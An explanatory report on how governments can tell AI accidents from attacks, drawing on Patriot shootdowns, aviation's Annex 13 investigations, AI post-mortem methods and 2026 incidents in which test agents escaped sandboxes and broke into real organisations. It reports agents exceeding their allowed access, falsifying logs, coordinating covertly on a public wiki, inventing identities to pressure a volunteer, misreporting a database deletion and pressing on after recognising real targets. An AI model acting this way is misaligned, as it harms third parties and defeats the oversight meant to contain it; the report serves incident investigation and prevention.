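Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before the harm, when the causes often lie much further back. They add a *structural* perspective, which considers how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how competition and other pressures shape the technology. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but disputed reading, this helped cause the war, even though the trains ran as intended.

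One AI example is Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared it would be oversensitive and make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

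The crash was an accident with structural causes, so the two categories can overlap. Ministers who have a few hours to decide whether they are under attack can leave the structural causes for later. But two states that want to prevent a similar accident need to consider those causes, because each may have rushed its systems into service out of fear of the other.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that the parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee, or even follow as they happen. *Tight coupling* means that one failure sets off the next before anybody can step in. The remedies conflict, because tight coupling calls for central control while complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they are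 built into the system, though they may be rare. One example is from 1979, when American computers falsely reported a major Soviet nuclear attack after somebody loaded data from a training tape just as a circuit briefly failed, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024).

Hawley calls errors like the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents." Ding only partly agrees. False tracks from radars working close together were hard to foresee, so the F/A-18 case fits the theory fairly well. But pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars often locked on to friendly aircraft. Ding blames the way the Army bought its software, with contractors building it to a fixed specification and soldiers trying it only when it was too late to change the design.

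His clearest counterexample comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The longer the system ran without a restart, the larger its timing error grew. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted anyone would run the system that long.

Hawley's history also weakens the idea that nobody could have prevented the 2003 shootdowns. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and after the war one of its investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Perrow's theory gives a government less of an excuse than it may seem to, because whoever puts a system that makes accidents inevitable into service has chosen to have some. A government also can't simply label an incident with a stray AI agent a normal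 accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that applying the theory to a particular AI system requires an account of the interactions that mattered.

### Risks that somebody accepted

The Pentagon's advisers had figures showing that some Patriot errors were likely. The IFF system had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board (2005) was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. If the chance of a fatal error were one in a million each time and the errors were independent, three million opportunities would give a 95% chance of at least one fatal error. An officer who did this calculation could have expected a shootdown without wanting one or knowing which aircraft would be hit.

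AI researchers disagree on whether to call such an expected failure an accident. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that the word absolves people who should have known better, and adds in the comments that "a known side-effect is not an accident." He was writing about AI that threatens human survival, a danger he expects to come mostly from people who trade some of everyone's safety for their own benefit.

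Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replies there that people get blamed for accidents all the time. His example is the presidential commission that investigated "the Accident at Three Mile Island", a partial meltdown at an American nuclear plant in 1979, and assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, says that calling a product's failure an "accident", as with the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, even encourages people to ask why the maker did not deal with the problem.

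Krueger is right that harm is not an accident when it was nearly certain. A commander who orders an agent to cut a city's power knows that hospitals will lose electricity, and cannot call the patients' deaths an accident because he only wanted to cut the power. His critics have the better case when the harm was only a risk. Almost any failure looks foreseeable afterwards, so excluding foreseeable ones would leave hardly any accidents. A government that had been careless would then have no truthful way to tell a rival that it had not attacked. It is better to use "accident" only for the absence of hostile intent and to report negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, as a separate finding.

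The line between a known side effect and an accepted risk is blurred, but it helps to ask whether the people in charge would have stopped if they had known for certain that the harm would follow. The Patriot crews would not have fired, while the commander who wanted the city dark would still have gone ahead.

Asking whether people *knowingly* accepted a risk works less well, because organisations can stop noticing risks. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. Engineers had recorded damage to the rocket seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. The managers sincerely believed that the last launch was safe. A test of their beliefs would clear them, but a test of the warnings on file would not, and an outsider can apply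 the second test more easily.

A state's claim of surprise is also weaker when the same type of error has happened before. In December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg mistook two returning Navy jets for anti-ship missiles, shot one down and narrowly missed the other, according to Task & Purpose. Patriot batteries had made the same type of error more than 20 years earlier, although the ship used a different defence system.

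### An agent in a security exercise

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to win a security exercise by breaking into a mock water utility and copying a file. Somebody has misconfigured the test network, so the agent can reach the internet. It finds a real utility in a rival country, mistakes it for the mock one and breaks in. Something similar happened in 2026, when agents broke into real organisations during tests.

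This is an accident because the tester intended an attack, but on a different target, much like the crew that fired at the Tornado. The evidence will still look bad, because the company's records contain an explicit order to break into a water utility. Clearing the tester will depend on the dated exercise plan, the mock network's address and any instruction to stay inside it.

Now suppose the agent writes, halfway through, that the utility seems to be real, and carries on because its task is to win. No person's intentions have changed, so the event is still an accident on the working definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) would instead class it as misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Governments can record what information the agent had and what it wrote without settling the philosophical question of whether an agent knows or intends anything.

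The difference matters when the victim decides what to demand. If the agent mistook the target, better isolation of the test network may be enough. If it recognised the target and went on, the same model may do so again wherever it runs. The two cases should be treated alike when the victim decides whether to retaliate. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution groups them this way in comments to VOA, separating accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Her grouping would have to be extended to systems already in use.

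Signs of a cover-up also do not establish whether an incident was an accident. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so a falsified log does not prove that a person was hiding something.

An incident that starts as an accident can become deliberate if someone learns of it and lets it continue. If an engineer reads the agent's note at nine in the evening and lets the agent run until midnight out of curiosity, the break-in becomes deliberate at nine. The same is true if a government learns about a stray agent and waits to see which files it brings back.

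In another version, an intelligence service deliberately sends the agent to shut down the utility, then claims that the agent malfunctioned. This is an attack with a false explanation. But a state that had launched something by mistake might also announce a malfunction. India did so after one of its missiles landed in Pakistan in 2022, although its own inquiry later blamed officers for not following procedure.

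If a service forges a test plan, investigators may find the forgery. A more careful service could instead leave a company's test network open, suggest an exercise whose target resembles the rival's utility, and wait. Every record would be genuine, and the tester would honestly deny any hostile purpose, because only the official who left the network open would have had one.

Repetition would be the best clue to such a scheme, so investigators would lack that clue after a single event. If stray agents were equally likely to end up in any of ten countries, the chance of five in a row reaching one particular rival would be 1 in 100,000. But where real agents stray depends on their task, so investigators would have to account for the kinds of exercise the company runs.

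### What an outside investigator could check

The table separates conditions that leave records from those that depend on somebody's state of mind.

| Question | Useful evidence | Could an outsider answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone direct the system against the victim? | The instruction, the exercise plan, the permitted addresses | Yes for written orders, if the owner supplies complete and genuine records |
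| Did the crew or agent mistake the target? | What the screen showed; what the agent read and wrote | Often, although an agent's written reasoning may not explain its behaviour |
| Had anyone warned of this failure? | Test reports, earlier incidents, internal messages | Yes, if the owner discloses them |
| Did anyone let the system continue after learning of the harm? | The times of alarms, messages and shutdown | Partly, because the victim's own logs show when the activity stopped |
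| Did anyone in control want the harm? | Orders, testimony, the choice of target | Only by inference |
| Did a government arrange the failure? | Intelligence, witnesses, a pattern across events | Rarely, and hardly ever from one event |

Even good access to evidence leaves gaps. The British board that investigated the Tornado had the jet's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from both countries' personnel, and it credited the US Army's help for the accuracy of its findings. It still could not say for certain why the IFF was silent, and gave a power failure as the most likely explanation.

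An official report can also leave out some of the people whose decisions mattered. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. Ding found that the Pentagon's 153-page report on the disaster refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system.

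For the purpose of warnings, two governments could define an accident by three conditions that leave records: no instruction directed the system against the victim, the operator stopped the system on learning what it was doing, and the owner kept the logs and opened them to inspection. A state could meet all three conditions and still be lying, but it would have to prepare the deception before the attack and stop the attack as soon as the victim complained.

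## How a post-mortem works and what an AI post-mortem needs

A government can back up its claim that an AI agent's break-in was an accident only if somebody has kept the records and lets outsiders examine them. Civil aviation has had an international procedure for investigating accidents since 1951. It is a useful model because an air crash often involves several countries. The airline may be from one country, the aircraft's designer from another, and the crash site in a third.

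### How states investigate an air crash

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets out the procedure for investigating aircraft accidents in *Annex 13* to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation.

The country where the crash happened leads the investigation, although it can delegate the work. It must secure the wreckage and photograph any evidence that might disappear. It must also notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the airline's home country, by the quickest means available. It must not delay the notice because some details are missing, and the same rule would suit AI warnings.

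Each notified country may send an accredited representative with technical advisers, some proposed by the airline or the manufacturer. The representatives can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, attend the reading of the flight recorders and join the discussion of causes. In return, they must share all the relevant information they have, and they may not reveal findings without the lead country's consent. A country whose citizens died has narrower rights. It can send an expert to the scene, and it receives the facts cleared for release and the final report. ICAO officials take part only if the lead country asks them to, according to ICAO's *Accident Investigation*.

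The lead country sends out a preliminary report within 30 days. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, summarizes the current rules for the next steps in *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026). The participating countries get 30 days to comment on the draft final report, or 60 if they ask for more time. The lead country either adopts their comments or appends them. It should publish the final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the crash. If the lead country never opens an investigation, another entitled country can ask in writing to take over, and should go ahead if it gets no reply within 30 days.

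The appended comments would be especially useful to governments that distrust each other, because the comments would let them publish one report without agreeing on every point.

### Why the investigators do not assign blame

Under the *no-blame principle*, the sole purpose of the investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The principle is meant to encourage witnesses to talk, since a pilot who expects prosecutors to use his answers will say as little as he can.

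Annex 13 therefore keeps the safety inquiry separate from any court case or disciplinary hearing, which other experts can conduct at the same time. Investigators may not release witness statements, cockpit voice recordings or their own analytical opinions for other purposes unless the country's justice authorities decide that disclosure matters more than the damage it could do to this and future inquiries. If investigators suspect sabotage or another hostile act, they must make sure the security authorities know at once. They can keep looking for causes without having to decide whether the crash was an attack.

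The same bargain covers events in which nobody was hurt. Under the annex, an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result". Every country must run a mandatory reporting system for safety problems and a voluntary one for problems the mandatory system misses. The voluntary system must protect its sources and not punish them. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposes a similar channel for AI, with names removed, so that engineers could describe failures without fear for their jobs. Anonymity would be harder to guarantee than in aviation, because there are thousands of airline pilots but perhaps only a dozen people who know how a particular unreleased model behaved in a particular test.

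### What the aviation model depends on

The long fall in airline deaths is only weak evidence for the model, because nobody can compare today's airlines with identical ones that never investigated crashes. The case for it rests mostly on its logic. Investigators find a fault and tell everyone who flies the same aircraft, and any country that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to say what action it will take or why it will take none.

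That logic depends on conditions that aviation happens to meet. Flight recorders survive most crashes. Airlines worldwide fly the same few types of aircraft, so a cracked part in one country is a warning to the rest. And almost every government wants the cause found, because its own citizens fly on the same planes.

Aviation's investigation system works much less well when governments do not want the cause found. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, crashes that occur in conflict zones or involve suspected hostile acts or defence secrets account for a disproportionate share of the investigations that never lead to a full public report. In March 2026, ICAO responded with new guidance for countries that have a conflict of interest. They can delegate the investigation, invite ICAO or a third country to observe it, or release verified facts early. The amendment applies from November 2028,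 and these steps remain optional. An AI accident that looks like an attack would raise the same difficulties from the start.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried something similar for computer security. In 2022, the Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private-sector experts who investigated serious breaches and recommended improvements. It examined Log4Shell (a flaw in widely used software), the hacking group Lapsus$ and the 2023 compromise of Microsoft Exchange inboxes, according to Gizmodo.

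In January 2025, the board was in the early stages of investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese-linked hackers who had broken into telecom networks, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this one. A memo quoted in The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* gave "eliminating the misuse of resources" as a reason. The order covered every committee, so it is not evidence that anyone meant to stop the Salt Typhoon inquiry, but it did remove the inquiry's investigators. A former member said that any successors would probably have to start from scratch, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

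Cybersecurity Dive reports that in February 2025 the department's incoming deputy secretary told senators that the department planned to reconstitute the board "at the right time". Senators were still asking for the board's return at the end of May, according to Senator Warner's office (2025).

The board had a weak legal basis because an executive order had created it and the head of its parent department could dismiss its members. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have put the board into law, which would at least have made it harder to remove all its members by memo. Aviation rules require an investigation authority that is independent of the regulator and of anyone else who could interfere.

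The board also had too little to do between inquiries. An analysis on Lawfare contrasts it with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. Between accidents, that agency's staff check whether anyone has followed their recommendations, analyse trends and train people. An AI board that met only after a disaster would have to relearn its methods each time, and nobody would check whether companies had fixed anything.

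### What is different about AI

Air-crash investigators usually have the wreckage, but AI investigators may find that the developer has since updated or withdrawn the model that did the harm, perhaps without telling anyone. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) therefore calls for *model version attestation*, a timestamped and verifiable record that links a behaviour to the exact model version, its settings and the data it had retrieved.

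They also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the chips' memory can vanish between one request and the next. The full text the model was working from usually disappears too, unless somebody logged it. Logs last longer. The model's weights and training data are the most durable and often explain the most, but they stay with the developer.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the result with an invented case in which an AI assistant steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has only its own logs and reaches a finding with medium confidence, while an outside regulator reaches one with low confidence. In an accident between states, the victim's government would start in the regulator's position. In aviation, the country where a crash happens can lead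 the investigation because the wreckage is there. After an AI accident, most of the evidence is in the developer's country, so the victim's investigators would need a right to go there and examine it.

AI systems also behave differently from one run to the next. A cracked part stays cracked in the laboratory, but an agent that gets the same task twice may do two different things, so a single rerun proves little. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, dealt with this by treating each suspected cause as a hypothesis to test. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, nearly always with a control version that lacked only the suspected cause, and ran agents on both versions several times. They measured the effect of the cause as

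effect = P(harm, with the cause present) − P(harm, with the cause removed).

In one of the incidents, in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The suspected cause was that the agent's software tests used the same database as the live site. In the rebuilt version, current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs. In the control version, where the tests used a temporary database, the records survived all 15 runs. Across all the incidents, five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, and in at most 1% of control runs.

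Failing to reproduce an incident is weaker evidence than reproducing it. If an agent does no harm in 15 runs, its true rate of harm could still be about 20%. The result also depends on which model is tested. The five current models did not reproduce 51 of the 108 rebuilt cases, but older or weaker models reproduced 23 of those 51 with the same set-up. In those 23 cases, an investigator who tested only the current models would have wrongly ruled out the suspected cause. Even a successful rerun shows only that the suspected cause could have produced the harm, and investigators need the original logs to show that it did.

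The cause of an accident can also lie in how the system was trained. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI was not sure why, but thought that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have caused the problem together.

An AI system's own explanation of an accident may be wrong. Replit's agent misreported what it had done, which is one reason Wang and colleagues judged harm by inspecting files and databases and ignored what the agents claimed. The reasoning a model writes out as it works is more useful, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always match how the model reached its answer. Training that penalises a model for reasoning about cheating can also teach it to hide the cheating. Investigators should check the written reasoning against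 the record of what the agent did, as they would check a witness statement.

Before looking for a cause, investigators should also check that an AI system was responsible. When Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with more detailed sources, they corrected 76 of them, and the sources contradicted two outright. In one of those two cases, a headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

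In the same catalogue, 62 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm had no attacker, which shows that agents can do a lot of damage without one. But ministers can't use this figure to estimate how likely it is that an attack closed a hospital, because the incidents come from public reports, mostly about ordinary business software, and would not include a successful covert attack.

### Which causes to look for, and where

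Ezell and colleagues offer the most complete framework so far for investigating AI agents. They adapted it from methods for studying human error in fields such as aviation. It sorts causes into three kinds.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback; training methods; the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*); *scaffolding*, the code that connects the model to its tools | System documentation, records of changes, the system prompt, scaffolding logs |
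| Contextual factors | The task; the tools the agent could use; the information it came across | The user's prompt, the pages and files the agent read, each tool's version, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice | Reasoning records, the agent's responses and actions |

Reasoning records, actions and timestamps can help with all three kinds. "Cognitive" refers only to visible mistakes and does not imply that the agent has a mind like a person's. These mistakes are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the system and its context, so an investigator who finds that "the agent misunderstood" still has to find out why.

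In 2025, researchers found a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, called EchoLeak, through which an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public record whether the assistant had misidentified the instructions as its user's, or had identified them as coming from elsewhere and followed them anyway. These two faults may need different repairs, and telling them apart would require the activity logs and the reasoning records.

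Such records may not be kept long enough. In 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Under agreements with some business customers, the developer normally stores nothing. OpenAI told Australia about the health-portal break-in after 84 days, when a 30-day log would already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a set period, extend that period when an incident needs investigating, and set a longer one from the start where an agent could do serious harm.

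### The hospital break-in, investigated

Suppose that investigators from both countries examine the hospital case. (All the details here are invented.) They first copy the company's logs, the text the agent was working from and the exact model version, along with the hospital's network records. Then they align the clocks. The hospital's clock runs an hour ahead of the company's, and if nobody corrected for that, the last hour of the break-in would match no commands at the company and would look like the work of a second intruder. In hospital time, the sequence is:

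- Six weeks earlier: the company updates the model, using training that rewards complete answers.
- Nine days earlier: a hospital contractor publishes a code file that contains a password.
- 17:00: a tester asks the agent for the waiting times and goes home. The system prompt lets it use "any available source".
- 21:17: after finding no public figures, the agent logs in to the hospital with the password.
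- 22:40: technicians notice the commands.
- 23:05: they disconnect the network and lose access to patient records. Ambulances start going to other towns.
- 08:50: the tester reads the log and calls a manager.

The system factors include the new training, the loose wording of the system prompt, and scaffolding that let the agent use any password it found. The contextual factors are a question without a public answer, a leaked password, and a network where one password opened many machines. The agent had written that the password was public, so the data must be too. That looks like an error of understanding, but the investigators cannot assume that this written reasoning explains what the agent did.

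So they build a mock hospital network and run the agent 30 times with the original system prompt and 30 times without the words "any available source". The agent breaks in during 12 of the runs with the phrase and three of the runs without it. If the phrase made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 100 such experiments. The phrase therefore contributed, but it was not the whole cause, because the agent sometimes broke in without it. They also run the model version from before the update 30 times with the original prompt. It breaks in only twice, so the new training probably contributed as well.

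*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a post-mortem protocol used on a working AI agent system. The protocol replaces the single root cause with a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer. In the hospital case, the trigger was the leaked password, the amplifier was a network design that took patient records down along with the outside connection, and the concealer was the company's lack of overnight monitoring. The protocol also requires an explanation of why the failure happened when it did and not before. If the tester had asked the same question two months earlier, the agent would have been running on the older model and would have found no password.

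Aviation investigators would go back further, to the decisions of managers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Sidhu et al., 2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, recommends the same for AI. Investigators need to know who at the company approved overnight tests with open internet access and nobody watching, what risks that person considered, and whether anyone objected. The study therefore recommends that companies preserve approval records and lists of accepted risks as well as technical logs.

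The evidence suggests that adding a line to the system prompt that forbids break-ins would be too weak. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a rule against messaging other agents failed to stop 39 of 50 agents that were missing a key they needed for their task. Requiring the user to confirm risky actions worked much better, and none of the five models caused harm in tests with that safeguard. The investigators therefore recommend that the company block any password the tester did not supply unless a person approves it, reward the model for admitting that it cannot find an answer, and monitor every test that has internet access. They also recommend that the hospital change its passwords and make sure that patient records still work when it cuts the outside connection.

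The final report can establish that no instruction named the hospital and that the company stopped the agent when it learned what had happened. If the investigators suspect that someone planted the password to lure the agent in, they should tell the security services of both countries, much as Annex 13 requires for sabotage. It is harder to say whether hostile governments would cooperate with any of this.

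### Does a no-blame inquiry let companies off?

In aviation, an inquiry that assigns no blame does not replace lawsuits or prosecutions. This matters for AI because a company whose agent shut down a hospital might be very happy with a no-blame inquiry. The final report of an aviation inquiry is public and sets out the causes, so a victim's lawyer can learn from it where to look. The 2010 edition of Annex 13 protects records of what people said and what the investigators thought, but not the raw flight data.

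The equivalent for AI would be to protect interviews with the tester and the engineers, and voluntary reports of near misses, while keeping prompts, logs and model versions available to the courts. The objection would be right if a company could keep its logs from a court by giving them to safety investigators. The no-blame principle exists so that frightened people will talk, and a large company with a legal department needs much less protection than they do.

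A jury might still never hear that an engineer admitted in a safety interview to ignoring an alarm. That drawback is worth accepting if the admission leads other companies to fix their alarms, but only if the law also requires companies to keep the logs. Otherwise, as Ezell and colleagues note, uncertainty about liability gives them a reason to record less.

### A checklist for AI post-mortems

The deadlines below come from aviation and would be a reasonable starting point for AI.

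- Freeze the evidence within hours, starting with what disappears first. Keep a working copy of the exact model version, even if the developer withdraws it from use.
- Choose investigators whom neither the developer nor the ministry concerned can dismiss, and give the victim's representatives access to the evidence.
- Establish what happened from the affected machines before relying on the agent's account or on press reports.
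- Look for several contributing factors, including management decisions, and test the important ones with repeated runs against a control.
- Publish the basic facts within 30 days and the findings within a year, with any dissenting comments attached. Leave out personal data and details that would help an attacker.
- Address each recommendation to somebody who can carry it out, and require an answer within 90 days.
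- Rerun the incident on every new model to see whether the repair still works. For Wang and colleagues, rerunning their whole collection on one model cost between $0.54 and $47.

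## The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 and how they were investigated

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems. Most of the agents were being tested at the time. No published account reports that anyone ordered an attack on the real victims, so the break-ins count as accidents under the working definition. They are also the first real cases for trying out the post-mortem checklist.

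### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test and broke into its live systems between 11 and 13 July. *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports that more than 1,200 agents took part.

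The agents downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data. Dubach (2026) also lists internal credentials and five customer datasets, which seemed related to the tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses.

Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion. The company reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led its staff to some Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company held half of the evidence, and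 they connected the two halves within a day of comparing them. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the same day that he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents sooner. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were scanning the research network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal server. They fixed the vulnerabilities they had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. These events would be strong evidence of negligence, though they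 do not suggest hostile intent.

Hugging Face was one of several victims. An executive at the cloud company Modal Labs said an agent had also hacked one of its customers' assets, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI counted four accounts on four other services.

In September, independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective also found that OpenAI agents had used a nearly dormant German-language programming wiki as a private message board for about two months, Fortune (2026) reported. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits. Anyone may edit the wiki, so this was not a break-in, but when moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. Two days after its report on the wiki, Fortune wrote that the researchers had found traces on several more sites.

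### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic's alignment assessment, published on 9 September, adds a fourth. All four happened during *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

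- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. It took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before the library's security software removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to enter that company's database.
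- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic has not named the victims or their countries. It identified the first three cases on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and disclosed the cases publicly on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

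Irregular, an outside firm, had built the exercises, and its mistakes also affected a second developer. OpenAI (2026) writes that Irregular told it on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website, again because the address matched a fictional target and the test machine was connected to the internet by mistake. A foreign security service that saw models from two rival American companies attack real organisations might well suspect that somebody had coordinated the attacks. The link was a shared supplier, which neither victim could have seen in its own logs.

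### Google and Meta

According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), Google admitted on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during safety tests about four months earlier, in May. Meta has disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into a company's systems during an evaluation. The Japanese report does not identify the victims or their countries, or describe any harm.

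### A government as victim, and a government as tester

In the Australian case, OpenAI's agent was working on a research question, not a hacking exercise. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got in, read public and non-public files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records. Three other government sites may also have been affected, according to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*, and Australian systems did not detect the intrusion when it happened.

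News of the Medicare break-in travelled slowly, according to documents tabled in parliament and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. Mynavi News reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention it. The company's email reached the agency's public mailbox on 10 September. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later and spent the next working days confirming that the flaw it described was real. The prime minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after the email arrived, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September.

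The email's wording probably caused some of that delay. Its stated subject was a "security vulnerability", and staff handled it as one, although the email also made clear that an OpenAI model had already been inside. A heading such as "our AI agent broke into your server" would have been harder to leave in a queue. OpenAI later apologised and said it would set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

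In late July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested AI agents by running a hacking challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI's technical paper, as Willison (2026) quotes it, concludes that to the best of AISI's knowledge "no real-world harm resulted".

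AISI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, its staff stopped the tests within about an hour, and it published its account a week later. Its case would still be the hardest to explain to a rival state, because AISI, unlike a company, is part of the government. If the volunteer had been a foreign official, Britain would have had to admit that a government body had started the agents, deliberately given them internet access, and switched off the filters against hacking.

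### What the investigators had to go on

Hugging Face's investigators used AI to analyse the recorded actions, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that they could run on their own machines. Safety filters could block any victim's investigators in the same way on the first night, when a government most needs an answer.

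OpenAI's investigators had the agents' outputs, written reasoning and training records. CrowdStrike, a security firm hired to help the company's lawyers, helped validate the main findings, and METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour. OpenAI concluded that the models had acted in a misaligned way in an unusual combination of circumstances: some of the test's tasks were impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignment. It also admitted that its containment had been too weak.

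AISI blamed persistence too, along with its own decision to leave internet access open and a fault in some prompts that made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately. The faulty prompts cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Anthropic did the most to test its explanation, and later revised it. In July, it called its first three cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend). The models had been told they were offline, and they kept writing that the systems around them were simulated. By September, Anthropic no longer took those statements at face value. Its investigators used *resampling*, which means returning to a chosen point in a recorded run, editing what the model sees there, and letting it continue.

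Edits that made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of computer output on its own, were much more likely to judge it real than the model had been during the incident. Anthropic named two faults: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

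The results for the other two models were different. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised it to. The internal model had decided to stop, which Anthropic found encouraging in July, but this may have been luck, because the model carried on in most of the reruns.

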